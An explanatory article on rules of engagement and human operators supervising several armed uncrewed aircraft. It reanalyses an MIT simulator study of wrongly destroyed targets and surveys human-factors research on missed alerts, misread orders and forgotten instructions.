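# Rules of engagement and wrongly destroyed targets: errors by busy operators who supervise lethal autonomous systems

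## What are rules of engagement, and what does the supervising operator have to do with them?

Rules of engagement are orders that set when, where, against whom and how a military force may use its weapons. Armed forces developed them for people who fire weapons or command those who do. Uncrewed vehicles now carry many weapons, and their developers would like one person to supervise several vehicles at once. This operator must keep every vehicle within the rules, even if the rules or the list of targets change while the vehicles are on their way. An operator busy with one aircraft may not notice in time that headquarters has called off the attack by another.

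It is hard to establish how often this happens. The most direct evidence is a small simulator experiment at MIT in which some participants destroyed targets they should have spared. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) describe it in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. Most of the other evidence is about people doing related work.

### What the rules contain and who may tighten them

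Following US joint doctrine, the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for US military lawyers, defines rules of engagement as directives from a competent military authority that set the circumstances and limits under which US forces "will initiate and/or continue combat engagement". The word "continue" means that the rules govern an attack already under way as well as the decision to begin one, so an aircraft three minutes from its target is still subject to them.

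Rules of engagement are mostly permissions and prohibitions. Real ones are generally secret, but the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers examples that any country can adapt. One permits attack on declared hostile forces inside a specified area. Another prohibits attack on specified property. A third requires forces to identify a target by sight, or by a combination of sight and other means such as thermal imaging, before using force against it.

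In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules and can issue extra ones for a region or a mission. Commanders further down may tighten the rules but not loosen them, and they must report it upwards if they restrict something the Secretary approved. Supplementary measures reserved for the President, the Secretary or a regional commander generally grant a permission, while those delegated to subordinate commanders all restrict. For an operator near the bottom of the chain, a change made by a commander just above will therefore usually be a new prohibition, and more than one level of command can add one.

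Countries also differ on whether commanders may do things the rules don't mention. Under the Sanremo template, they may not, except in self-defence. US commanders may generally use any available weapon or tactic unless a measure restricts it. An operator under the US default who never sees a new restriction therefore can't tell from the other rules that one is missing.

Rules of engagement are subordinate to the law of armed conflict, which consists of treaties and customary law that no commander can waive. The law requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, and it forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Rules of engagement may be stricter than the law but never looser. For instance, a commander may forbid any attack that would foreseeably cause civilian damage, even where the law would accept some, or order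 forces to disable a target instead of destroying it. An attack can therefore break the rules of engagement and still be lawful. A "wrongly destroyed target" is one that an operator or machine destroyed although a restriction barred the attack. It is evidence of a broken order, but not by itself of a war crime.

### Lists and tasking orders

Two other kinds of document can bar an attack, though they are not strictly rules of engagement. A no-strike list names places and objects that forces may not attack, typically ones such as hospitals and embassies. A restricted target list usually covers targets that forces may attack only under set conditions. Cole and colleagues place both lists in targeting directives, which accompany the rules. The first question in their model checklist is whether the rules or orders authorize the attack, and the second is whether the target is on a list. If authority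 is missing or the target is listed, the attack may not go ahead. Later questions cover military value, civilian harm, precautions and warnings. Even the last step, which permits the attack, requires continued monitoring and reassessment if circumstances change.

The air tasking order is a separate document that assigns targets, times and aircraft for a mission. Operations orders, not rules of engagement, assign missions and tasks. So when headquarters takes a target off the tasking order, the operator no longer has an instruction to strike it, but the rules of engagement have not changed.

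"Targeting restriction" is a convenient name for any instruction that bars an attack on a given target, whichever document it comes from. The source may not matter to the operator, since the attack is barred either way, but anyone comparing studies should take it into account. A participant who bombs a cancelled target may have understood every rule of engagement but missed a change of plan.

### From headquarters to the screen

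Before a mission, the rules usually come as part of the operation order or linked to it. A military lawyer briefs the commander and staff, and the troops may get a card with the main points. Boddens Hosang (2021), a legal official at the Netherlands Ministry of Defence, notes that combat pilots normally carry a summary in their "Special Instructions", and that the cards for individual soldiers differ in content from the full rules. The person at the controls may therefore receive only a shortened version of the rules.

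During a mission, changes to the rules come by message. Commanders request a new rule, a higher authority approves it, and a further message puts it into effect. Some rules apply only once a named commander activates them. The *Operational Law Handbook* warns lawyers that the rules may be "quite fluid" in the first days of an operation and advises them to make sure they see every such message immediately. Watching for these messages is part of a staff lawyer's job, but the operator has to keep track of the changes while also looking after aircraft.

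In an invented example, an operator supervises four armed aircraft, and the air tasking order sends Aircraft 3 to bomb a vehicle depot at 12:20. At 12:10 a surveillance team reports that families have taken shelter there. The targeting staff at headquarters cancel the target at 12:14. An officer in the operations centre checks the target number and forwards the cancellation at 12:16. At 12:17 it appears as one line of text in the operator's message window, between a fuel warning for Aircraft 1 and a question about the weather. The map still marks the depot as a live target because nobody has updated it. Relaying the cancellation has taken three of the six minutes that were left before the strike. The operator has three minutes to read the line, match the target number to an aircraft, see that Aircraft 3 has armed its weapon, and withdraw the order to attack.

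### The operator's share of the decision

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automated systems, watches them and steps in when needed. Mitchell and colleagues break it into a cycle of planning a task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the result. Stopping Aircraft 3 is an intervention, but it depends on earlier monitoring.

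Systems differ in how much the machine does alone. A common scale, proposed by Sheridan and Verplank, runs from level 1, where the human takes every decision and action, to level 10, where the computer ignores the human. Levels 5 and 6 are important for weapons. At level 5, management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. At level 6, management by exception, the machine carries out the action unless the operator stops it within a limited time, called the veto window. Suppose the operator has not read the cancellation for Aircraft 3 when a box appears on the screen at 12:19:30. If the operator does nothing, the aircraft keeps its bomb under management by consent, where the box requests approval, but drops it under management by exception, where the box announces release in thirty seconds.

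US policy classifies these weapons differently. The retired US Air Force general David Deptula quotes the definition that the Pentagon adopted in 2023 in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, an essay in favour of such weapons. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This class includes operator-supervised systems, which are designed to let operators override them but can select and engage targets without further input. The definition no longer has the word "human" before "operator", but the same directive defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

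The US line between semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons depends on who selects the target, while management by consent and management by exception differ in who triggers the action. A system managed by exception is therefore not necessarily operator-supervised. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* finds the supervised class closest to the popular phrase "human on the loop", for a person who watches and can intervene. Aircraft 3 flies against a depot that people chose in advance, so it would arguably count as semi-autonomous even if it released its bomb automatically after a thirty-second warning. The wording of the directive may change, since the White House has told the Pentagon to review it. US policy already obliges operators to follow the applicable rules of engagement, whatever the weapon's class.

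The two arrangements also lead to different kinds of error when a target is wrongly destroyed. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, taking a wrong action, from errors of omission, failing to take a required one. An operator who approves the strike on the cancelled depot makes an error of commission, while one who lets the veto window run out and the strike go ahead makes an error of omission. Either can come from automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine displays or does without enough checking.

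### Measuring a busy operator

Workload is how much of an operator's mental capacity their tasks take up. *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Hooey, Kaber and colleagues, 2017) divides the mental part into the effort of perceiving things, of making sense of them and deciding, and of choosing and carrying out a response. Automation does not reliably lower workload. It can add work, such as monitoring the automation itself, and can leave people with so little to do for so long that they become complacent.

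Researchers usually measure workload in one of three ways. The NASA Task Load Index, arguably the most widely used, is a questionnaire that asks people to rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, and their own performance, effort and frustration. People normally fill it in afterwards, so it captures a whole session better than a thirty-second spike, which may be long enough for an operator to miss a cancellation. Response time on a secondary task tracks changes more closely, because the experimenter sends the operator minor questions during the mission and times the answers, on the theory that an overstretched operator answers late. However, the questions also take up some of the operator's attention.

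The third measure is the share of time the operator is busy. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research that puts a sensible ceiling at 0.7 of total operating time. They also give a standard formula for how many vehicles one person can control:

FO = NT / IT + 1

FO ("fan-out") is the number of vehicles. NT, the neglect time, is how long a vehicle can manage alone before its performance drops too far, and IT, the interaction time, is how long the operator needs to put it right. If a vehicle can manage for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the formula allows four vehicles. But four vehicles at 20 seconds each fill the whole 80-second cycle, so the operator is busy 100% of the time and has no time for an unexpected message. Under the 0.7 ceiling, the same figures allow 2.8 vehicles, which in practice means two. Mitchell and colleagues raise a related objection, that the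 formula leaves out the time vehicles spend waiting when several need attention at once.

Situation awareness is an operator's knowledge of what is going on, which a busy operator can have and an idle one can lack. The engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and foreseeing what comes next. In the invented case, the operator has to see the line of text, understand that its target number belongs to Aircraft 3, and foresee that the aircraft will release its bomb in under three minutes. An operator who fails at the first level misses the restriction, and one who fails at the second misreads it. An operator who fails at the third knows about the cancellation but wrongly believes there is time to deal with the fuel warning first.

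### Two meanings of "late"

A restriction can arrive late in the mission, when the operator may be tired or may have already handled several re-planning events (changes, such as new or cancelled targets, that force an operator to alter the plan). It can also arrive late relative to weapon release, shortly before the weapon leaves the vehicle. The two kinds of lateness are independent. A cancellation that arrives twenty seconds before the first strike of the day is early in the mission but very late relative to release, while one that arrives in the eighth hour, for a target still an hour away, is late in the mission but early relative to release.

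Operators usually cannot stop a weapon once they have released it. Boddens Hosang observes that after an automatic system defending a ship or base has fired, the operator can only shut it down to prevent further shots. Some missiles accept a new target in flight, so the operator can still redirect them after launch.

The second meaning depends on how much of the remaining time the operator can use. Mitchell and colleagues split a vehicle's waiting time into three parts: the time before the operator notices that it needs attention, the time it spends in a queue behind other vehicles, and the time the operator takes to solve its problem. They were describing vehicles that need help, but the same sum applies to a vehicle that somebody has to stop. If the operator notices the cancelled depot after 70 seconds, spends another 60 finishing with Aircraft 1 and needs 40 to find and withdraw the attack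 order, the total is 170 seconds out of the 180 available. If the fuel warning took 15 seconds longer, the bomb would be released before the operator could withdraw the order.

Studies can easily confuse the two meanings. If most cancellations in a test scenario come near the end, and each leaves little time before release, a cluster of errors in the final minutes could be due to fatigue, short notice or both. A count of wrongly destroyed targets is not enough to separate these causes.

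## What happened when an experiment counted wrongly destroyed targets?

Mitchell and colleagues ran their experiment for Boeing's Phantom Works to find out how much help a computer should give one person who supervises several aircraft. They mostly measured delays, workload and awareness, but they also counted how often a participant destroyed a target after receiving an order to leave it alone. This happened once in the twelve quieter half-hour sessions and seven times in the twelve busier ones.

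### The mission and the participants

Each participant supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves and took off with a complete plan covering 19 targets. If nothing unexpected happened and the operator acted promptly, the aircraft would reach every target with 30 seconds to spare. The operator then had a ten-second window to arm the weapon and a 20-second window to fire it. An aircraft that reached a live target circled there until the operator fired or sent it on.

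The experimenters put 7 unexpected re-planning events in the low-tempo session and 13 in the high-tempo session. They included new targets, new danger areas, aircraft failures and changes to which targets needed photographing after a strike. The events came in groups about three minutes apart. A group was always a single event in the low-tempo session, but could be two or three events within a minute in the high-tempo session. Every participant did both sessions back to back, so the experimenters could compare each person's performance at the two tempos. They balanced the order of the sessions so that practice or tiredness would not favour either tempo.

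The twelve participants, ten men and two women, stood in for real operators. Nine were Air Force officers or members of the reserve officer training corps, and nine had some experience as pilots, averaging about 120 hours. None had flown an uncrewed aircraft, apart from limited use of commercial remote-controlled planes. They trained for 90 to 120 minutes, including practice with every type of re-planning event, and had to reach a minimum standard before the test. Two needed an extra practice session. Mitchell and colleagues say that this was too little training to make anyone an expert, and that more training could change the results considerably.

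### How the operator learned that a target was barred

A cancellation arrived as a red message from an intelligence commander in the chat window, with an audio alert. Red meant the operator had to change the plan immediately. The same window also showed questions from superior officers in bold black, about one every two minutes, and routine notices in plain black.

Participants had a ranked list of objectives on a screen beside them. Obeying changes to the mission came second, after getting the aircraft home on time and ahead of destroying targets. Answering questions came last. The chat window therefore mixed some of the most important messages with the least important ones, and the operator had only the colour and the sound to tell them apart. The sound may not have helped much, because an aircraft under fire and a refused request to postpone a strike also set off audio alerts. Mitchell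 and colleagues do not describe the tones, so it is unclear whether an operator could recognise a cancellation by ear.

The participants failed to follow changes to the air tasking order (ATO). Mitchell and colleagues define the error they counted as firing on a target that had "already been removed from the ATO", although in one passage they describe a target becoming off limits as a change in the rules of engagement. The MIT report has an appendix called "Rules of Engagement", but most of it consists of operating rules for the simulator. For instance, an aircraft may arm only over its target and may fire only inside the firing window. Participants could not break these rules because the software disabled the arming and firing buttons whenever the conditions were not met.

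The targets do not seem to have been friendly either, although the executive summary calls them that. The body of the report describes them only as targets that the tasking order no longer included. The closest match in the list of re-planning events is the transfer of a target to a different strike mission. If the red messages announced such transfers, the barred targets were still enemy sites that another formation was due to attack. An operator who missed the message would then have seen nothing else to warn them off, such as a hospital symbol on the map.

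### Four levels of automation

Mitchell and colleagues gave three participants each of four versions of the software:

- **Manual.** A table listed each aircraft's arrival times and deadlines, and the next action the operator should take.
- **Passive.** A coloured timeline showed the same information for the next 15 minutes.
- **Active.** The computer also highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once, and suggested which deadline to postpone.
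- **Super active.** The computer armed and fired by itself unless the operator objected. This is management by exception.

At the first three levels, the operator had to click once to arm and again to fire. Under management by exception, the aircraft could destroy a barred target without any action by the operator. A yellow box appeared up to 30 seconds before the aircraft armed, and a red one up to 30 seconds before it fired, each with a countdown and a way to veto the action. An aircraft on schedule could fire about ten seconds after arming, which would give the operator roughly 40 seconds between the first warning and the shot. The computer checked that the aircraft was in the right place at the right time but did not act on cancellations, so it would attack a cancelled target unless the operator vetoed the attack or removed the target from the aircraft's plan.

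Mitchell and colleagues call all eight mistakes errors of commission, but letting a countdown run out is an error of omission. The total therefore combines two kinds of failure that may have different causes.

Mitchell and colleagues left management by consent out of the four levels because they thought it too similar to the others. The recommendations at the active level were about deadlines, not weapons.

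### Who made the errors

The published results rank the levels but do not list errors operator by operator. The summary statistics make it possible to reconstruct most of the pattern. An average of 0.333 errors per session over 24 sessions gives the total of eight. The standard deviation, 0.565, fits only if six sessions had one error each and one session had two. Only one way of distributing these errors among the levels also agrees with the published ranking and reproduces both of the published significance tests:

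| Level | Who armed and fired | Barred targets destroyed, high tempo | Barred targets destroyed, low tempo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Operator | 3 | 0 |
| Passive | Operator | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Active | Operator | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Management by exception | Computer, unless vetoed | 2 | 0 |

The single low-tempo error came from either the passive or the active level, but the statistics do not show which. The eight errors came from six of the twelve operators. One manual operator made two in the same session, and the operator who made the low-tempo error also made one at high tempo.

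Another published number fits this reconstruction. Operators under management by exception correctly stopped an attack on a cancelled target 13 times. Each operator nominally had two chances to err at low tempo and three at high tempo, so three operators had 15 chances, which equals the 13 correct cancellations plus two errors.

### Did the faster tempo cause more errors?

Mitchell and colleagues compared the two tempos with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test and reported p = 0.034. If tempo made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 3.4% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

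The test ignores anyone who made the same number of errors in both sessions. On the reconstruction above, five of the twelve operators made different numbers of errors in the two sessions, and all five made more at high tempo. If tempo made no difference, each of the five would be equally likely to do worse in either session, and the probability that all five would do worse in the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. This exact value falls just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level. The test gives the published 0.034 when it is run with a standard approximation intended for larger samples. A one-sided test, which checks only whether high tempo was worse, gives 0.031, but researchers should choose a one-sided test before they see the data, and nothing suggests that Mitchell and colleagues did.

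A more serious problem is that the high-tempo session gave operators more chances to make errors. It had three cancelled targets, while the low-tempo session had two, so an equally careful operator would make 50% more errors at high tempo. The Wilcoxon test compares raw counts and doesn't adjust for this.

Error rates are a fairer comparison, because the twelve operators had two opportunities each to err at low tempo (24 in total) and three each at high tempo (36 in total). The rates were 1 in 24, about 4%, at low tempo and 7 in 36, about 19%, at high tempo. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.128, which means that chance alone would divide eight errors at least this unevenly between 24 and 36 opportunities about one time in eight. Each rate is also very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals, from nearly zero to 21% at low tempo and from 8% to 36% at high tempo, overlap widely.

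Fisher's test is an imperfect fit here because it treats each chance of error as independent, although some operators were probably more careless than others. It also assumes that every chance arose, but Mitchell and colleagues say some did not. Cummings and Mitchell (2007), in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, the journal version of the study, explain that an operator could destroy a barred target only after guiding an aircraft to it. Operators who were so overloaded that they lost control of the schedule, and whose aircraft never got there, therefore had no chance to make the error.

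This probably makes the high-tempo rate look lower than it was. The appendix on scoring lists how often participants failed to complete each target, which averages about 6% at low tempo and 26% at high tempo. If aircraft failed to reach the barred targets at those rates, there would have been about 23 real chances at low tempo and 27 at high tempo. The error rate at high tempo would rise to 26%, and Fisher's test would give p = 0.055. That adjustment is a guess, and the 15 accounted-for chances under management by exception suggest that few were lost at that level. Still, it shows that a reasonable change of assumptions can move the result most of the way to the usual 0.05 threshold.

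The experiment had another weakness, which more participants would not fix. It used one low-tempo scenario and one high-tempo scenario, so everyone faced much the same five cancellations. If one of the three at high tempo came only twenty seconds before the strike, or named a target whose number resembled another's, that message alone could have produced most of the seven errors. The cause would then have been short notice or a confusing number, not tempo. Mitchell and colleagues do not break the errors down by target. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to vary which targets headquarters cancelled, and when, at both tempos.

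Even so, tempo probably had some effect. Mitchell and colleagues tested ten measures, and seven of them, including the count of wrongly destroyed targets, were significantly worse at high tempo. Participants rated their workload higher (p < 0.001) and took longer to answer questions in the chat window (p = 0.003). Their overall scores (p = 0.001) and observers' ratings of their situation awareness (p = 0.002) both fell. Aircraft also spent longer waiting because the operator had not noticed that they needed attention. These delays made up 63% of all waiting time at low tempo and 72% at high tempo. An operator who takes longer to notice an idle aircraft might well take longer to notice a red message too. But the count of wrongly destroyed targets is the only one of the seven measures that directly concerns missed restrictions, and its evidence is the weakest.

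### Was management by exception more dangerous?

Mitchell and colleagues write in their executive summary that management by exception performed best on several measures but had "a greater number of catastrophic events". Their results do not support the conclusion that automatic firing caused the wrong attacks. A Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether any group differs from the others, gave p = 0.878 for the level of automation. If the level made no difference, differences at least this large would still appear nearly nine times in ten.

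The manual level had the most wrongly destroyed targets, as stated in the report's conclusion. At high tempo, management by exception had two, while the passive and active levels had one each. Over both sessions combined, management by exception tied with one of those two levels. The case against it therefore rests entirely on a difference of one target, or none, between groups of three people.

The evidence that management by exception improved the overall score is also limited, because automation had only a marginal effect on that score (p = 0.076). At high tempo, management by exception did significantly better than the active level (p = 0.032), where participants had overloaded themselves trying to rearrange the schedule, but not significantly better than the manual or passive levels.

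The scoring system also penalized wrong attacks lightly. Operators lost 45 points for destroying a barred target, the value of one medium-priority target of average difficulty. That was roughly 4% of the points available, and the same as the penalty for bringing one aircraft home 45 seconds late. Destroying two extra medium-priority targets would more than make up for it. Mitchell and colleagues chose the figure on the reasoning that an order not to fire takes the place of the target's own value. A real commander might penalize a forbidden attack far more heavily, and a large enough penalty could change the ranking of the four levels. "Best overall" therefore means best under a formula that let operators offset a wrongly destroyed target with a little extra speed.

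### How Mitchell and colleagues explain the errors

Mitchell and colleagues offer separate explanations for the two levels with the most errors. Manual operators had to keep comparing the table of deadlines with the mission clock on the other screen, and they developed a regular scanning pattern to do it. Mitchell and colleagues think this pattern helped the operators keep up but became so automatic that they fired without thinking. The researchers also suggest a simpler cause, that workload was high and operators usually had little time between the order to abort and the scheduled strike.

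Mitchell and colleagues blame complacency for the errors under management by exception. They say operators left arming and firing to the computer without watching it closely, possibly because of automation bias. They find this striking because the same operators had the best ratings for understanding the current situation. Operators used the veto box for only five of the 13 attacks they correctly stopped. For the other eight, they took the extra steps of changing the plan itself, commonly by removing the target. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that these operators understood the problem and were not just clicking on boxes.

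Thirteen successes in 15 attempts are hard to reconcile with complacency. The two errors could just as easily have come from two people who were looking elsewhere when the message arrived. The high awareness ratings may also be partly an artefact. One of the two indicators used for them was the time that aircraft spent idling at targets because the operator had lost track of them. Aircraft idle less when the computer fires on schedule, whether or not the operator is paying attention.

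Another possible explanation would cover both levels. Manual operators and those under management by exception were the slowest to answer questions in the chat window, where cancellations also arrived. They may also have been slow to get to the red cancellation messages, either because they had little attention to spare or because their displays kept them looking elsewhere. With only eight errors across four groups, this is no more than a hypothesis, but a later experiment could test it by measuring how long operators take to open or acknowledge each cancellation.

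### Missed, misread or too late?

The experiment does not show why each target was wrongly destroyed. In the appendix on scoring, Mitchell and colleagues refer only to targets destroyed because of "missed or ignored orders". An operator might have failed to see the red message, matched it to the wrong target, or understood it and run out of time. Each of these errors would appear in the results as one wrongly destroyed target.

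The recordings might have shown what caused each error. The software logged every mouse click and chat message, and an experimenter took notes throughout. An operator who removed Target 12 when the order named Target 21 had probably misread the order. An operator who had already selected Target 21 when the aircraft fired had probably understood the order but acted too slowly, and one who never touched the plan had more likely missed the order. Mitchell and colleagues used these records to classify the causes of waiting time but published no similar analysis of the eight errors.

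They also do not report when in the session the errors occurred. The remark about short notice refers to the time left before weapon release, not to time in the session. The only published observation about the later part of the mission is that, at the active level, the longest queues of waiting aircraft formed towards the end of the high-tempo sessions, when several difficult changes arrived together. This observation is about delays rather than errors, and the active level had one of the lowest error counts.

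### How large an experiment would settle it?

If the true error rates are 1 in 24 and 7 in 36, an experiment would need about 69 independent opportunities for error at each tempo to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold, according to the standard formula for comparing two proportions. A correction that brings the formula closer to Fisher's exact test raises this to about 82. Each low-tempo session in the MIT scenarios offers only two opportunities, so an experiment using them would need 35 to 41 participants, while Mitchell and colleagues had twelve. Planners would also have to allow for some people being consistently more careless than others, because the opportunities would then not be independent and the calculation would not hold exactly.

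These numbers are probably optimistic, because small studies that find a difference tend to exaggerate it. If the true rates were 5% and 10%, an experimenter would need about 435 chances at each tempo. Comparing levels of automation would also take far more operators. At high tempo, operators made two errors in nine nominal chances under management by exception, and two in 18 under the passive and active levels combined. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 176 chances on each side, or 59 operators per group instead of three.

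### What followed on the same simulator

The journal version adds no new participants and gives the same counts, one and seven. Cummings and Mitchell say more plainly than the 2005 report that the difference between levels was not statistically significant. They still conclude from it that management by exception may not be acceptable where a mistake is as serious as wrongly releasing a weapon, though it may suit reconnaissance. This experiment gives that advice very little support, though it could well be good advice.

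The two versions also differ on how the researchers measured situation awareness. Mitchell and colleagues report that they discarded the answers to the chat questions because these did not agree with the observers' ratings, and used the ratings instead. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the results to the chat questions, but their p-values are identical to those for the ratings in the 2005 report. One description must be wrong. The discrepancy doesn't affect the count of wrongly destroyed targets, but it weakens the claim that operators under management by exception erred despite knowing more about the situation.

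A later experiment did not test management by exception again, though doing so could have strengthened the evidence considerably. According to *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control* (Brzezinski and Cummings, 2006), operators in that experiment armed and fired the weapons themselves. Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee reported the experiment in *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management*. They tested 15 new participants on the same scenarios, again at both tempos. To improve the active level, they compared three displays for managing deadlines. The best one showed how postponing a strike would affect a single aircraft's schedule.

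Cummings and colleagues report overall scores, awareness ratings and the number of requests to postpone strikes, but not how many targets were wrongly destroyed. If the scenarios kept their cancellations, the 15 participants would have had 30 nominal chances to err at low tempo and 45 at high tempo. Adding the original twelve participants would bring the totals to 54 and 81, close to the number needed to confirm a difference as large as the one in 2005. The researchers calculated the overall scores as before, so they presumably had to know how many barred targets each participant destroyed.

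## Why would an operator miss or misread a restriction?

A restriction protects a target only if six steps succeed. The restriction must appear on the operator's display, and the operator must notice it, understand it, remember it for as long as necessary, match it to the right vehicle and target, and act before the vehicle releases its weapon. One failed step is enough for the target to be wrongly destroyed. If each step succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, about one restriction in six would still fail (0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83).

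Mitchell and colleagues did not publish which step failed in their eight cases, so evidence on individual steps must come from other experiments. Three of those described below used military tasks: naval air defence, an Army map display and robot reconnaissance. Most of the others simulated air traffic control, where one person also directs several aircraft and must sometimes break from routine to follow an order. No participants in these experiments were asked to call off an attack.

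### What the display shows

The first failure can happen before the operator does anything, as in the invented case where nobody updated the map after headquarters cancelled the depot as a target. Software can also show a change in a way that people easily overlook.

Durlach and Chen (2003), in *Visual Change Detection in Digital Military Displays*, tested how well people notice changes on a map display that the US Army was already using in the field. Eighteen university students watched a map that never held more than one icon besides their own, and reported every change they saw. They always noticed when an icon appeared or disappeared. When an icon changed from one type of vehicle to another, they missed about a quarter of the changes, and nearly half of those between a wheeled vehicle and a Bradley infantry carrier. Operators might miss a restriction at least as often if their display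 marked a barred target with a small change of symbol.

The same display had a counter for waiting messages, sorted by urgency. Participants noticed about 90% of the increases but took nearly 8 seconds on average to notice them, compared with 1.5 to 3.5 seconds for changes on the map. They had no other task at those moments. If a cancellation only raises the number on such a counter, an operator could lose a quarter of a 30-second veto window before opening the message.

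### Looking without seeing, and not hearing the alarm

Durlach and Chen also gave participants occasional tasks on the display, such as sending a text message. When an icon changed just as participants finished one of these tasks, they detected the change only about half the time. The researchers compared 11 such changes with identical ones at quiet moments, and detection was never better after a task. Psychologists call this failure change blindness. People normally notice a change because something flickers or moves, but a window closing at the same moment hides that signal.

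People can also look straight at a change and not notice it. In *Supporting dynamic change detection* (Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2016), 51 students defended a simulated frigate. They classified aircraft by threat, judged how soon each hostile one would arrive, fired missiles, and watched for aircraft that turned hostile. Students using the standard display missed 13% of the changes, meaning that they did nothing about the aircraft for 15 seconds.

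An eye tracker showed that these students had looked at 89% of the changed aircraft within the 15 seconds. The 11% they never looked at cannot account for all of the 13% they missed, so at least one miss in six involved an aircraft they had looked at. They had looked at such aircraft for a total of about 0.7 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for the ones they detected. This is the closest of the attention experiments to weapons work, but a student who missed a change failed to shoot at a real threat, whereas an operator who misses a restriction may allow an attack that the rules forbid.

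Operators can hear an audible alert wherever they are looking, but they can still miss it when they are busy. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which twenty students guided one simulated aircraft along a corridor, and later two. As they did so, they heard a tone about every four seconds and had to press a button whenever they heard the higher-pitched tone that stood for an alarm. They missed 29% of the alarms with one aircraft and 46% with two. The second aircraft did not measurably reduce their guiding accuracy, so a supervisor who looked only at how well the aircraft were flying would not have known that the students were missing more alarms.

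These percentages probably overstate how often an operator would miss a real alert. The students lost points for guiding errors but not for missed alarms, and a commander's order matters more to an operator than a beep does to a student. The stage with two aircraft always came second, so tiredness may explain part of the increase. In an earlier study on an easier version of the same simulator, participants missed only about 6% of the tones under high load.

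Causse and colleagues found that showing 21 other aircraft on the screen instead of 5 had no effect on missed alarms. This suggests that mental effort matters more than clutter, although the wider evidence on clutter is mixed. *The unnoticed zoo* describes an experiment in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during a visually simple task, but only seven did during a demanding one. Four later experiments with listening tasks found no such effect.

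Operators may also hear an alarm and disregard it. *P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* describes the "cry-wolf" explanation of missed cockpit alarms, in which frequent false alarms teach pilots to distrust them. The operators at MIT may similarly have learned to discount sounds, since not every alert meant an urgent order.

Time pressure can also narrow attention. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, describes a study in which airplane pilots decided faster but less accurately when short of time. They relied on the most conspicuous information and did not use other cues. The fixed scanning pattern of the manual operators at MIT may have been a similar habit.

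### Complicated orders

An operator who has noticed a message can still misread it. Suppose the message is "Do not engage Target 21 unless Aircraft 2 confirms the road is clear". An operator who skips the word "not" will attack. One who overlooks the exception will make the safer mistake of holding fire even after Aircraft 2 confirms. One who relies on a ten-minute-old confirmation will attack, believing the order allows it.

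A condition can be easy to follow if the operator can see whether it applies. In *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control*, McGuire and Gutzwiller (2025) tested 101 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, 88 of them active-duty officers. The participants steered a robot through rooms and sorted identity badges in each one. They pressed one key for military badges and another for civilian ones, but a third if the badge belonged to a medical doctor. Doctors' badges had "M.D." printed on them, and participants followed this exception about 93% of the time.

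Orders become harder to follow when the operator has to check several things. In *Varying the Complexity of the Prospective Memory Decision Process*, participants in a simulated air traffic control task forgot more special actions when they had to check more features of each aircraft. This suggests that a ban that depends on location, time and target type would cause more errors than a ban on one marked target. The study did not test negative orders or orders with an "unless" clause, so it does not show how often busy operators would misread them.

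### Forgetting an order and falling back on routine

Operators can often carry out a restriction as soon as they read it, by removing the target from the vehicle's plan. If they put this off, or intend not to press "fire" when the time comes, they have to rely on prospective memory, or remembering to do something later. *Remembrance of Things Future*, a paper on NASA's human factors site, explains that this is difficult because nobody tells the person when to stop the current task, so they have to "remember to remember".

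*Prospective memory in dynamic environments* (Stone, Dismukes and Remington, 2001) describes a fatal collision at Los Angeles airport in 1991. A busy controller told an aircraft to wait on a runway, intending to clear it for take-off as soon as she could. She forgot it was there and cleared another aircraft to land on the same runway.

Stone and colleagues then tested this kind of forgetting in the laboratory. Twenty-eight students directed simulated planes along a fixed route. In each seven-minute trial they received three orders to divert a particular plane. Each order stayed on the screen for ten seconds, and the student had to carry it out one, three or five minutes after it vanished. The researchers counted an error when a student selected the right plane but sent it along the usual route, and could still repeat the order correctly when the trial ended. The student had remembered the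 order but followed the old routine, a slip psychologists call habit intrusion. Students made more of these errors with seven or eight planes on the screen than with three.

In a second experiment, participants repeated a spoken text aloud while they worked. They directed the routine planes as well as before but forgot more diversions, presumably because talking kept them from mentally rehearsing the orders. An operator talking on the radio might likewise seem fully in control but forget a restriction.

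In *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control* (Wilson, Strickland and colleagues, 2019), seventy students passed aircraft on to the next sector by pressing H. Once per trial, a message told them to press an arrow key instead for one particular aircraft, and they had to click a button to confirm that they had seen the message. They pressed H by mistake more often as the delay grew from 37 to 117 seconds. The published fit of the paper's statistical model implies that the students got at least about a fifth of the 2,052 orders wrong. A click on "Acknowledge" is therefore poor evidence that an operator will carry out the order.

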